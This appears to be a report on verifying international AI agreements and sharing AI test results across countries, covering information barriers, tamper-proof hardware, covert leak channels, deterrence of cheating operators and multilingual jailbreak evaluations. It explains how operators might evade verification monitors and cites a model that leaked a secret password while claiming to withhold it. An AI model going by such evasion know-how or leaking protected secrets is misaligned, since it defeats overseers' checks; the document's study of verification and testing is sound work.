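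Since the late 1980s, researchers have been working on *information barriers*, which compare a secret measurement with a standard both sides have agreed on and show the inspector only a yes or a no. Cankaya's sealed facility, which reruns samples of a data centre's work and releases only a verdict, applies the same idea to AI.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began developing an information barrier together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes this barrier, a battery-powered device that measures gamma rays from a piece of plutonium and reports whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold, without revealing the ratio. The engineers wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in code close to the processor's instructions, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate.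 They tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014.

The partners concluded that designing a device jointly can help both sides trust it, provided they agree in detail on the data, analysis, hardware and software. They still called their own device a research tool, because tests on known samples had shown how often it might err in a laboratory but not how to interpret a pass or a fail from an unknown object in the field.

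Verifiers also need to know what surrounds the equipment. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played inspectors at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Security rules prevented the hosts from explaining how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether someone might fool the radiation detector. Similarly, a verifier who doesn't know where a building's other cables run can't be sure that a network tap, even a perfect one, captures all the traffic.

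Norway and the United Kingdom also distinguish trust from confidence. Two states that barely trust each other may still be confident that they would notice cheating. A verification system has to provide that confidence even if trust never improves.

### Who supplies the device?

The inspector may suspect that a device supplied by the host has a hidden switch that turns every result into a pass, while the host may suspect that a device supplied by the inspector has a hidden recorder. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed inspectors to supply their own equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), they had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly taking it apart, with the inspector present, and kept it in a host-controlled building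 between uses.

These rules helped the host more than the inspector, because each examination or period of storage gave the host a chance to tamper. This was acceptable under New START because the treaty's instruments made only limited measurements. According to the paper, a treaty that involved measuring warheads directly would probably need stricter authentication.

One solution is for the inspector to supply several identical copies. The host picks all but two at random and takes them apart, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. If the inspector has rigged two of *n* copies, the chance that exactly those two survive is

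2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

With ten copies, this is about 2%, and with fifteen it is just under 1%. But the host must be able to recognise a rigged copy when it takes one apart, which modern chips make difficult. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* suggests another approach, in which the physical device and its built-in software arrive separately.

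### Machines simple enough to inspect

Kütt and Glaser propose using a processor so old that nobody could have sabotaged it for this use. They built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502's circuits and built a working replica from individual transistors, so it is probably the best-understood processor.

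The machine sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the count in each range, *M*ᵢ, with the count from a trusted reference object, *T*ᵢ. It then adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ.

A small total means the objects match. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the reference and added a weak caesium source to represent a fake. The test clearly distinguished the two in 150 measurements of each, with each measurement taking two to three minutes. They have not tried it on a warhead, and they still want to compare the processors with the known design under an X-ray microscope.

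Kowitt and colleagues went further and removed digital electronics. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. It counts neutrons that pass through an object and arrive within either of two short periods. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons due in the first period but few of those due in the second, so the ratio of the counts depends on how much uranium-235 the object contains. A uranium foil of secret thickness disguises the result, but the inspector can still compare two objects measured through the same foil.

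The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a gap six times the measurement error. The raw signal, which might reveal secrets, passes through only 15 of the 500 parts. However, the objects were simple plates, and the team hasn't tested the circuit against a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. The detector, cables and power supply would also need authentication.

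Machines this simple can't rerun a modern AI model. Checking one long answer can take hundreds of trillions of operations, but a circuit of 500 parts can only count pulses. Equipment for checking AI therefore has to include chips that at least one side distrusts.

### Each side trusts only its own chip

Baker and colleagues envision taps that both sides have vetted. Cankaya advises against trying to build chips that two rivals can both trust, and would instead have each side rely only on its own devices. Both sides would then need to inspect only a few simple parts that contain no computer.

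The main component is an optical splitter, which copies a light signal. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. Another component is a one-way link, which has a laser but no detector at one end and a detector but no laser at the other. Inspectors could remove any of these components without warning and take them to a laboratory.

The splitter lets the prover check every hash that leaves the verifier's tap, but the light could still carry a hidden message in its colour or timing. The prover's relay therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then releases it on a fixed schedule. A second splitter sends a copy of the relay's output back to the verifier's device, which checks that the relay didn't change the hashes.

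If the verifier added a secret to the message, or the prover altered it, the other would notice. A prover that hacked the tap would also have to make it produce believable hashes, because a tap that sent nothing would alert the verifier.

In the sealed facility, where three parties' computers must agree on a verdict, each party can use an ordinary AI chip for the heavy calculations without trusting it. A small, carefully checked computer gives the chip the model and the user's question but withholds the answer that the prover recorded, so a rigged chip can't simply repeat it.

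This design avoids the problem that defeated earlier attempts to build a mutually trusted device, but it depends on the computers having different weaknesses. If all three share a piece of code or a faulty component, one attack could defeat them all. The parties also have to guard the equipment, since cross-checks are useless if someone can rewire it. Cankaya suggests guards and inspectors from different backgrounds, who would watch one another as well as the machines. Nobody has yet built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration of the gateway, the device that cleans and records traffic at the edge of the data centre, would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

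### How much could leak from a sealed building?

The taps and cross-checks cover only the cables that both sides know about. A prover could try to communicate with its own chips by another route, such as radio or the power lines. MIRI proposes metal enclosures, power filters, sensors and surprise inspections, as well as jammers that drown out any remaining signal. These measures work because noise limits how fast a signal can carry information. The maximum rate, in bits per second, is

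*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. With a billion hertz available, keeping *C* below 1,000 bits a second requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. The verifier's sensor can subtract the jamming noise, because the verifier knows its pattern, but the prover can't.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or up to about 0.5% of the racks' price. This excludes the cost of guards. The design comes from a three-week survey of published research, so engineers still have to test it. The design is meant to limit leaks to a few thousand bits a second, since eliminating them would be far more expensive.

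At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take

8 × 10¹² bits / 10³ bits per second = 8 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 250 years, to leak. Smaller secrets would escape much sooner.

| Secret | At 1,000 bits a second | At 5,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Model of one terabyte | 250 years | 51 years |
| Model with 70 billion weights, one byte each | 18 years | 3.5 years |
| Model with 7 billion weights, compressed to four bits each | 11 months | 2 months |
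| One megabyte of program code | 2 hours | 27 minutes |
| Two-page description of an algorithm | 40 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Encryption key of 256 bits | A quarter of a second | A twentieth of a second |

A limit on how fast data can leave the building protects large secrets better than small ones, and small secrets can still be valuable. If a company spent a year discovering a better way to train models, the main idea might fit on two pages. A short decryption key could be just as valuable to a spy who had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights. A prover that secretly used its own chips to test whether a new method worked might only need to send out a yes or a no.

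The limit is therefore too loose for the sealed facility, where the verifier's computer handles the prover's weights and code. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there. A deliberate disagreement between the computers leaks one bit. If the verifier can also see which check failed, the choice of one check out of 3,200 can convey up to 11 bits. Releasing all the day's verdicts together, or none of them, would reduce the leak.

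The facility may be only three racks, so the parties can guard it much more carefully than the rest of the data centre. But if every data centre has one, there are many to protect. Sharing a few facilities between data centres would make guarding easier, but the prover would then have to send its most sensitive data off site.

### Making cheating too risky

The defences don't have to stop every attack if the prover is a covert adversary, a model that Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. With *q* as the chance of detection, *L* as the cost of being caught and *G* as the expected gain from cheating, such a prover stays honest when

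*qL* > *G*.

Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a government, and exposure would cost it $40 billion in sanctions, lost chip supplies and a rival's response. Any chance of detection above 25% should then deter the government. An openly hostile hacker can fail repeatedly and keep trying, but a state that wants to appear compliant may incur the full $40 billion loss the first time it fails.

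This makes several imperfect defences useful together. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of detecting the run in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 27% in the first month and 85% over six months. The methods may not be independent, though, and a state can test attacks on copies of the equipment until one gets past all three.

The model also assumes that the government fears exposure. If the government expects the training run to bring a military advantage worth $100 billion, a $40 billion penalty won't deter it even if detection is certain. Verification can then only warn the other side in time to respond. The threat of exposure also won't deter an official who believes the rival is already cheating, because that official may expect the agreement to collapse anyway.

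### Telling a fault from a violation

A cheat may also hope to blame a malfunction. If the other parties would accept that excuse half the time, the chance of detection needed to deter the government in the example rises from 25% to 50%. Suspicion can fall on an innocent party too. In August 1997, American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test after instruments detected a tremor near the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Later analysis placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and the US government accepted that it had not been a nuclear explosion.

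Hardware in large data centres regularly fails without anyone cheating. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3, that 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Measuring instruments fail too. On one day of Kowitt and colleagues' experiments, the neutron counts varied by more than 15% although the set-up hadn't changed, and the team left unstable days out of its main result.

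The number of mismatches can be evidence of cheating. Suppose a verifier reruns 3,200 requests a day and innocent faults spoil one result in 100,000. An honest operator will average about one mismatch a month. An operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records will average about 97, too many for innocent faults to explain. But an operator that falsifies only one record in 100,000 will average about two, and an honest operator would have two or more in roughly a quarter of all months. The cheating operator could hide 170,000 false records a day among the ordinary faults if its fleet answers 17 billion requests a day.

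Checks that require judgement will cause many more false alarms. If a program that looks for banned uses wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the same 3,200 checks will produce 32 false accusations a day, and someone will have to review them.

Investigators can trace a mismatch by looking for a pattern. If all the bad results come from one chip, the chip is probably defective, and investigators can test it in a laboratory. If every record after a certain date fails, the operator may have installed a software update without declaring it. In that case, the mismatches should disappear when investigators rerun the records with the correct version. A cosmic ray should corrupt only one result.

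A cheating prover can imitate these patterns, for instance by running secret work on a chip it reports as defective. Investigators should therefore look at evidence that the prover locked in before it knew about the investigation, such as its commitments to the same chip's other results.

If the prover refuses to help, the parties may not need to establish what happened. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

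The hardest case is a prover that cooperates fully but still can't explain the mismatch. Cankaya leaves the details of an investigation open because they are partly a political question. The verifier could collect more data before accusing anyone. If it made ten times as many checks for a month in the example, an honest operator would have about 10 mismatches and the careful cheat about 19. Flagging anyone with more than 15 would catch the cheat about 80% of the time and wrongly flag an honest operator about 4% of the time. The parties could agree on that limit before either knew whose results would exceed it.

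## How can one country's evidence count in another?

Two rival governments can produce a result they both believe if they agree on their equipment and on how many mismatches they will tolerate. Other governments have no obvious reason to accept that result. Even among friendly governments, a test run by Singapore's institute doesn't automatically count in the EU. If countries can't use each other's evidence, a developer selling in thirty countries may face thirty sets of tests, and a country that can't run its own tests will have no evidence to rely on.

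### Three kinds of interoperability

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of interoperability. Technical interoperability lets different systems exchange and use data. Regulatory interoperability is deliberate overlap between rules, for instance when several countries write the same standard into law. AI testing needs a third kind, because two laboratories can exchange files and work under the same law but still measure different things.

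Suppose a laboratory in Japan sends an American company's new model 1,000 dangerous requests, half in English and half in Japanese, and reports that the model answered 12 of them unsafely. The company forwards the report to the European Union, Singapore and California.

Exchanging the data is the easiest part. Each recipient needs software that can open the test log, and the makers of open test tools could agree on a common format. The format would have to define what each number means. If one program records the share of safe answers and another the share of unsafe ones, the same model scores 0.988 in the first and 0.012 in the second.

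The recipients also need to know who translated the requests, who decided which answers were unsafe, and whether the model had its usual safeguards, so that they can tell what the laboratory measured. A test in English and Japanese may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves in Polish.

Even a report that everyone understands may have no legal effect. Going by the laws as written, since there is no decided case to go by, the three recipients would treat it differently:

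| Recipient | What its rules require | What would probably happen to the report |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, and the European Commission can run its own evaluation | The developer could add it to its evidence, but the Commission could repeat the test |
| Singapore | No general AI law requires such a test; the government promotes voluntary testing | A customer or regulator could accept it, but no legal approval would follow |
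| California | Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part | The developer could cite it if it bears on such a risk; otherwise the state would ignore it |

The EU is stricter about certain high-risk products, which an approved body must assess before sale. A foreign body can do this only if the EU has an agreement with its country. The EU has long had mutual recognition agreements with Japan and the United States, but they were written for goods such as telecoms and electrical equipment.

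An excellent report can also be useless in another country if it doesn't cover what that country's rules require. According to Faveri and colleagues, New York City lets employers use automated hiring tools only if the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The Japanese laboratory didn't test for bias, so its report wouldn't help an employer there. The US government doesn't offer a national test that could replace all the others either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House finalised in August 2026, is voluntary.

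### Who checks the certifiers?

Other industries have dealt with much of this problem through a chain of checks:

1. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publishes requirements.
2. A *certification* body, usually a private firm, audits a company against them, or a laboratory tests a product.
3. An *accreditation* body checks that the certifier or laboratory is competent.
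4. Accreditation bodies from different countries inspect one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent.

The last step is a form of *mutual recognition*. Two international organisations, one for laboratories and one for certifiers, ran it until they merged in 2026 into the Global Accreditation Cooperation. Its arrangements include accreditation bodies from the United States and China.

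American law already relies on this chain for children's toys. The US consumer safety regulator accepts tests from Chinese laboratories that a participating body has accredited and the regulator has approved, so rivalry doesn't rule out mutual recognition. But toys are easier to test than AI models. American law limits lead to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can check its instruments on a sample with a known lead content. AI evaluators can't check their tests this way because nobody has a reference model whose true rate of unsafe answers is known.

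In AI, the chain works mainly for management systems. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, keep records, audit itself and correct its mistakes. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. A laboratory could seek accreditation for tests of models under the general laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, but it would need a validated method. Governments have not agreed on a method for measuring, for example, how much a model helps with weapons.

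A management certificate provides very little evidence about a model. The benchmark organisation MLCommons points out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify the measurements needed to show that a model stays within acceptable risk. One company might tolerate unsafe answers to 5% of dangerous requests and another to 0.1%, and both could earn the certificate if they documented their limits and followed their procedures. The certificate contains no fingerprint of the weights and no test score, so a buyer can't use it to tell which model is running or how it behaves.

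A certificate also does not guarantee that the company will avoid operational mistakes. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited certificate under the standard, and later attributed two incidents involving its models partly to poor operational security.

The certificate also has limited legal value in Europe. The AI Act addresses the risks a product poses to people, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so European standards bodies decided to write a separate standard for the quality systems the Act requires.

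The chain is even weaker in poorer countries. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America for *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a report released in February 2026 by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups. One practitioner said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI. Accreditation that requires expensive credentials may also shut out local testers who know the languages and risks best.

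### What happened when governments tested together

Nine national institutes and the EU's AI Office have formed a network to develop better tests. The nine are from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, mostly to find out why their results might differ.

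The second exercise, which ended in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and people in each institute then checked its judgments.

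On average, people rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaking, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English.

The automated judge was a bigger problem for comparing countries. It disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of the Japanese results and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable but the judge flagged only 41. A country that allowed at most 15% unacceptable answers would pass the model on the judge's count (about 10%) and fail it on the human count (about 20%). For the second model, the judge flagged 11 answers and people flagged 30.

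In both sets, the human raters agreed with the judge on every answer it flagged. The judge could save reviewers some work, but somebody would still have to read the answers it passed. The agreement may also overstate the judge's accuracy, because the raters could see its verdicts before giving their own.

Many of the judge's mistakes involved answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In a French test, a model instructed not to reveal a password replied that it couldn't, but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012". That was the password, yet the judge accepted the answer.

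Raters also differed. When a French and an English rater saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, only the French rater thought the detail was enough to act on. Local law can also change the right verdict. A model that recites all of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* might pass in Canada but fail in France. Canada's team pointed out that the poem came out of copyright in Canada in 2016, but in most of the EU copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the poem is protected there until the end of 2035.

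Even so, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, not from the raters. Translation caused some of those differences. A Malay version of a request to "forge" handwriting used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Raters also marked many Telugu answers as harmless because the answers were nonsensical or irrelevant. A model can therefore look safe in a language only because its output in that language is poor, and a later, fluent version may not be safe.

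Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. The Japanese team reported that 63.7% of jailbreaking attacks in Japanese succeeded against one model, which means it resisted 36.3%. In the exercise's overall findings, the worse-performing model in Japanese gave acceptable answers to around 50% of such attacks. If both figures refer to the same model, the gap is large, but it may be due to differences in scoring as well as differences between the teams' systems. The Japanese team also found one model slightly safer in Japanese than in English on a small privacy test, 91.7% to 89.6%, but that is a difference of one answer out of 48.

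A smaller experiment suggests that the language gap persists. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put the same 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, for a total of 35 out of 375. Part of the gap could come from the machine translation of the requests or from the small model that judged the answers. Even so, a regulator in Nairobi who had only the English result would have good reason to ask for another test.

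The third exercise, in July 2025, examined *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes translated English tests into eight other languages and used two automated judges instead of one. Automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Singapore ran the main tests, while France and South Korea tried variations. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

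Laboratories in other fields deal with such disagreements through *proficiency tests*. An organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and scores each one by

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* the accepted value and *σ* the spread that the organiser considers normal. By convention, a score beyond 3 in either direction means that the laboratory has to find out what went wrong. In the Japanese example, suppose the organisers accepted the human count of 20% and considered a spread of 3 percentage points normal. A laboratory that relied on the automated judge would report 10% and score about −3.3. The network could run such tests regularly with a fixed set of recorded answers, so that differences between laboratories' models or chips wouldn't matter.

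It has not published another joint exercise since, though the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that it has issued a guide to best practice. All the exercises have involved governments on reasonably good terms, and China isn't a member. The disagreements described here arose between testers who were trying to agree, so rivals should expect larger ones.

### One report for several governments, one label for buyers

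Countries can share evidence at lower cost by having companies answer one set of questions for all of them. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework based on the code. Companies describe how they identify risks, secure their models and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round.

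The OECD's reporting framework makes companies' practices easier to compare and saves companies from writing a different report for each government. But it is voluntary, and the OECD doesn't audit the answers. A foreign regulator can use the answers to find out what a company says it does, and then ask for the test logs.

MLCommons is trying to supply the missing measurements with its AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers will be able to take practice tests while they adjust a model, then an official test with secret questions. MLCommons also plans a simple risk label for buyers and a framework for adding regional and language-specific tests.

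A shared label would help a hospital or ministry that can't interpret a test log, but it depends on choices that the buyer doesn't see. In the first version of AILuminate, most grades were relative to a reference system. "Good" meant that a system gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference. If the reference gave unsafe answers 2% of the time, a "Good" system could give them anywhere from 1% to 3% of the time, which may be acceptable for a shop's chatbot but not for a crisis line.

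Among the sponsors, Google and Microsoft sell AI models and KPMG sells audits. They have reason to want a test that customers believe, but also to prefer one that their products or clients can pass. A developer might also use the practice tests to learn how to pass without making the model much safer outside the test. Secret questions help only if they differ enough from the practice ones. A government that uses the label should therefore ask who can change the questions and the grades, and whether independent researchers can examine both.

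### Countries that cannot yet check for themselves

Dias shows that countries have very unequal resources for testing AI. The American and British institutes had 2025 budgets of about $82 million and $65 million, while India and Brazil initially allocated roughly $2 million and $7 million to comparable work. About 75% of the world's AI computing clusters are in the United States and another 15% are in China. India alone has more than 120 languages, and Africa has at least 1,500.

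A large evaluation is expensive. Stanford University's HELM project, which tested 30 models in 42 scenarios, spent $38,001 on access to commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of chip time on open ones. A country with eight suitable chips would need more than three months to repeat the tests of open models. Repeating the tests of commercial models in each of India's 22 official languages would cost about $836,000 at the same prices, which is over 40% of India's $2 million.

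However, HELM's figures date from 2022, and using a model of a given ability costs far less now. The six-language test of Llama took about two hours on a desktop computer. A lack of computing power is therefore a weaker excuse than it was for not testing small open models. But outsiders can test a closed frontier model only on the developer's terms, however much computing power they have.

It is harder to find people who can write and judge the tests than to buy chips. A widely used American test for bias leaves out caste, which matters greatly in India. To adapt it, Indian researchers had to check every question template, have people verify the templates for local relevance, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and devise new measures before they could test anything.

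Privacy law can also be an obstacle. A research centre in Kenya resorted to costly methods that leave data on local devices because data protection rules in the region restrict moving it. A small country may also fear that demanding evidence from a foreign company will lead to trade retaliation or the loss of aid, which better testing tools can't prevent.

Dias recommends that countries first decide which risks matter to them, then adapt open tools and datasets with local experts. This is probably the best of the remedies. It needs little computing power, and the Indian group Tattle Civic Tech has used this approach to write about a thousand prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes for Hindi speakers. The prompts can also test later models, although developers may train on them if they become public.

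Where testing is too difficult, the report suggests prioritising checks on companies' organisation and procedures. These checks are affordable and better than nothing, but they provide the least information about the model of any kind of evidence. A ministry should treat them as a reason to ask for test results rather than as a substitute for them.

The report's other main remedy is cooperation, with richer countries lending experts, tools and computing time, and neighbours pooling what they have. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, give reasons to be careful about the terms of such cooperation. They studied who designed the tests and who controlled the computers, money and access to models in 12 African evaluation projects and the three joint exercises. African researchers often supplied language skills, data or tasks while outsiders controlled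 the rest.

Kenya is the clearest example. In the second exercise, its institute rated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design without leading the exercise, and only Kenya's has no record of running the models. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models in any of the exercises either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents don't show whether either country wanted to run them.

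More equipment alone wouldn't have changed this. In a study of AI for foetal ultrasound, hospitals in five African countries contributed scans, but researchers in Barcelona designed the evaluation and ran it on a single consumer graphics card. Adan and colleagues rate only two African projects as highly independent, and in both, the researchers controlled the design and the resources. The sample is small, and the ability to run tests is part of how they define independence, so the link between control and independence is weaker evidence than it looks.

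They propose that joint tests give every participant direct access to the models, let each lead at least one part, and guarantee the right to publish. This would cost little, and the network could do it in its next exercise. It would show fairly quickly whether the weaker institutes lack skills and computers or have never had the chance to participate fully.

Rich countries also have gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries from public information. Most had reasonably well-developed institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance.

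### Whose test becomes the common one?

Mutual recognition can lower standards when the tests behind it differ. If every country must accept every other country's laboratories, a developer can choose the most lenient. It could also exploit luck. Suppose a borderline model has a 20% chance of passing at any one laboratory. If the developer tries five and shows only the best result, its chance of having a pass to show is

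1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Requiring developers to register each test in a public log before it starts would expose this trick. Regular proficiency tests would help with lenient laboratories, if countries could stop recognising those that did badly.

Faveri and colleagues expect regulatory interoperability to reduce this kind of shopping around. It should if the countries have the same requirements, but countries that recognise one another's results before agreeing on requirements would make the problem worse.

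A common test has a different drawback, because someone has to write it and each government would like its own methods to prevail. In February 2026, NIST said that the US institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the institute's own efforts. Though American methods may well be good, a Chinese official could reasonably object to a test that the US institute had shaped and China had no part in writing. Poorer countries have even less say. According to a UN survey that Dias cites, 118 countries took part in none of seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN in 2024, including the G7's code.

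This dispute came up on a panel at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026). Singapore's minister Josephine Teo argued for an assurance system built on testing, standards and independent checks. Vukosi Marivate, who works on African language technology, criticised Singapore's idea that a company could test once and comply globally. He warned that this approach could overlook local languages and the ability of local policymakers to monitor the systems. The joint exercises support Marivate on languages, but they don't show that every test has to be local. A model's ability to find flaws in software, for example, depends much less on where its user lives.

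Governments could therefore share a core of tests for dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and add local tests for hate speech, fraud, privacy and similar matters. Scientists from rival countries can already agree on what needs studying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including some from Alibaba, Tsinghua University, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But they took part as individuals, and a list of research priorities is still far from a test that their governments would accept.

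For the shared core, countries may find it easier to recognise each other's measurements than each other's verdicts. The Japanese laboratory would report 12 unsafe answers out of 1,000, broken down by language and type of request, along with the answers on which its raters disagreed. A country with a limit of 1% would reject the model and one with a limit of 2% would accept it, and neither would have to repeat the test. Because each country would apply its own limit, a lenient government could no longer lower the standard for the others.

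This arrangement requires far more disclosure than a certificate does. Test questions about weapons have to stay secret, so foreign reviewers might need to examine them in an enclave or a guarded room. Countries without reviewers would still depend on somebody else's verdict, but they could choose whose verdict to accept.

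## Who would run the checks, and would states accept them?

A country that relies on someone else's verdict needs to know who saw the evidence, who could have suppressed a finding, and how much an outsider can check. The answers depend mainly on who runs the inspections. The United States and China could inspect each other, or leave the work to an international agency, a network of national institutes or accredited private auditors.

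| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who can block a finding | What outsiders can check for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers inspect each other | The two governments | Either one, by refusing access or leaving the agreement | Satellite images and public records |
| International agency | Its inspectors, and member states as far as the rules allow | The inspected state, by restricting access; a large enough group on the governing council | Members can analyse shared data; others can read published reports |
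| Network of national institutes | Mostly the institute in the developer's own country | That country's government | Other institutes can repeat a test if they have access to the model |
| Accredited private auditors | The auditor, under a contract | The company, through redactions or by ending the contract | The published report and the auditor's accreditation |

Mutual inspection leaves the checks to the two governments with the most expertise and the strongest motive to catch each other cheating. New START worked this way and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Other countries could do nothing about it. If the two powers share nothing with a third country, it has only the methods that *Verification methods for international AI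 agreements* (2024) calls national technical means, which need little or no access to the suspected country.

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a foreign state or an international body examines the activity itself, from indirect verification through a domestic regulator. They say verifiers will probably prefer direct checks because they give more reliable information, while those being checked will prefer a domestic intermediary that can shield their secrets. An international body could also certify that each country has written the agreed standards into its law, as in civil aviation. Or states could send experts to review one another, which is how the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, evaluates countries' controls on money laundering.

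China already accepts a mixture of foreign and domestic inspection in its civil nuclear industry. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works there alongside two Chinese bodies. It suggests this arrangement as a precedent for AI, but warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence to enforce even national law. The precedent is also weaker than it sounds, because China and the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA inspections only at facilities they have volunteered. An AI agency would have to apply its strictest checks to these five states, which are now subject to the IAEA's most lenient ones.

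National institutes already have testers and some access to models. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that they work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on the technical capacity for verification. But the institutes answer to their governments, which may not want to embarrass a leading domestic company, and China isn't in their existing network. Private auditors can start soonest, but the company they examine may be able to redact important evidence. When METR examined Anthropic, the company could redact most of the best evidence.

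These arrangements can be combined. Since 1991, Argentina and Brazil have had a joint agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear sites, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. Similarly, American and Chinese teams could check each other while an agency gave other countries a view of the results. Harack and colleagues think an institution is most useful when three or more states have to follow a complicated procedure together, but they take no position on whether AI needs one.

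### What carries over from the nuclear agency

Debates about an "IAEA for AI" usually concern the institution as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools one at a time, without taking a side in those debates. The agency compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings and with information from open sources and other states. Krawec attributes much of the agency's effectiveness to this cross-checking, which needs no radioactive material and could work for AI.

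Some of the agency's desk work could also be adapted to AI. Its open-source database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and software tags them by country and facility. Analysts confirm or discard the entries for their assigned countries, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. A similar database for AI could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. A civil society group could run it, although it would miss whatever companies and governments kept secret.

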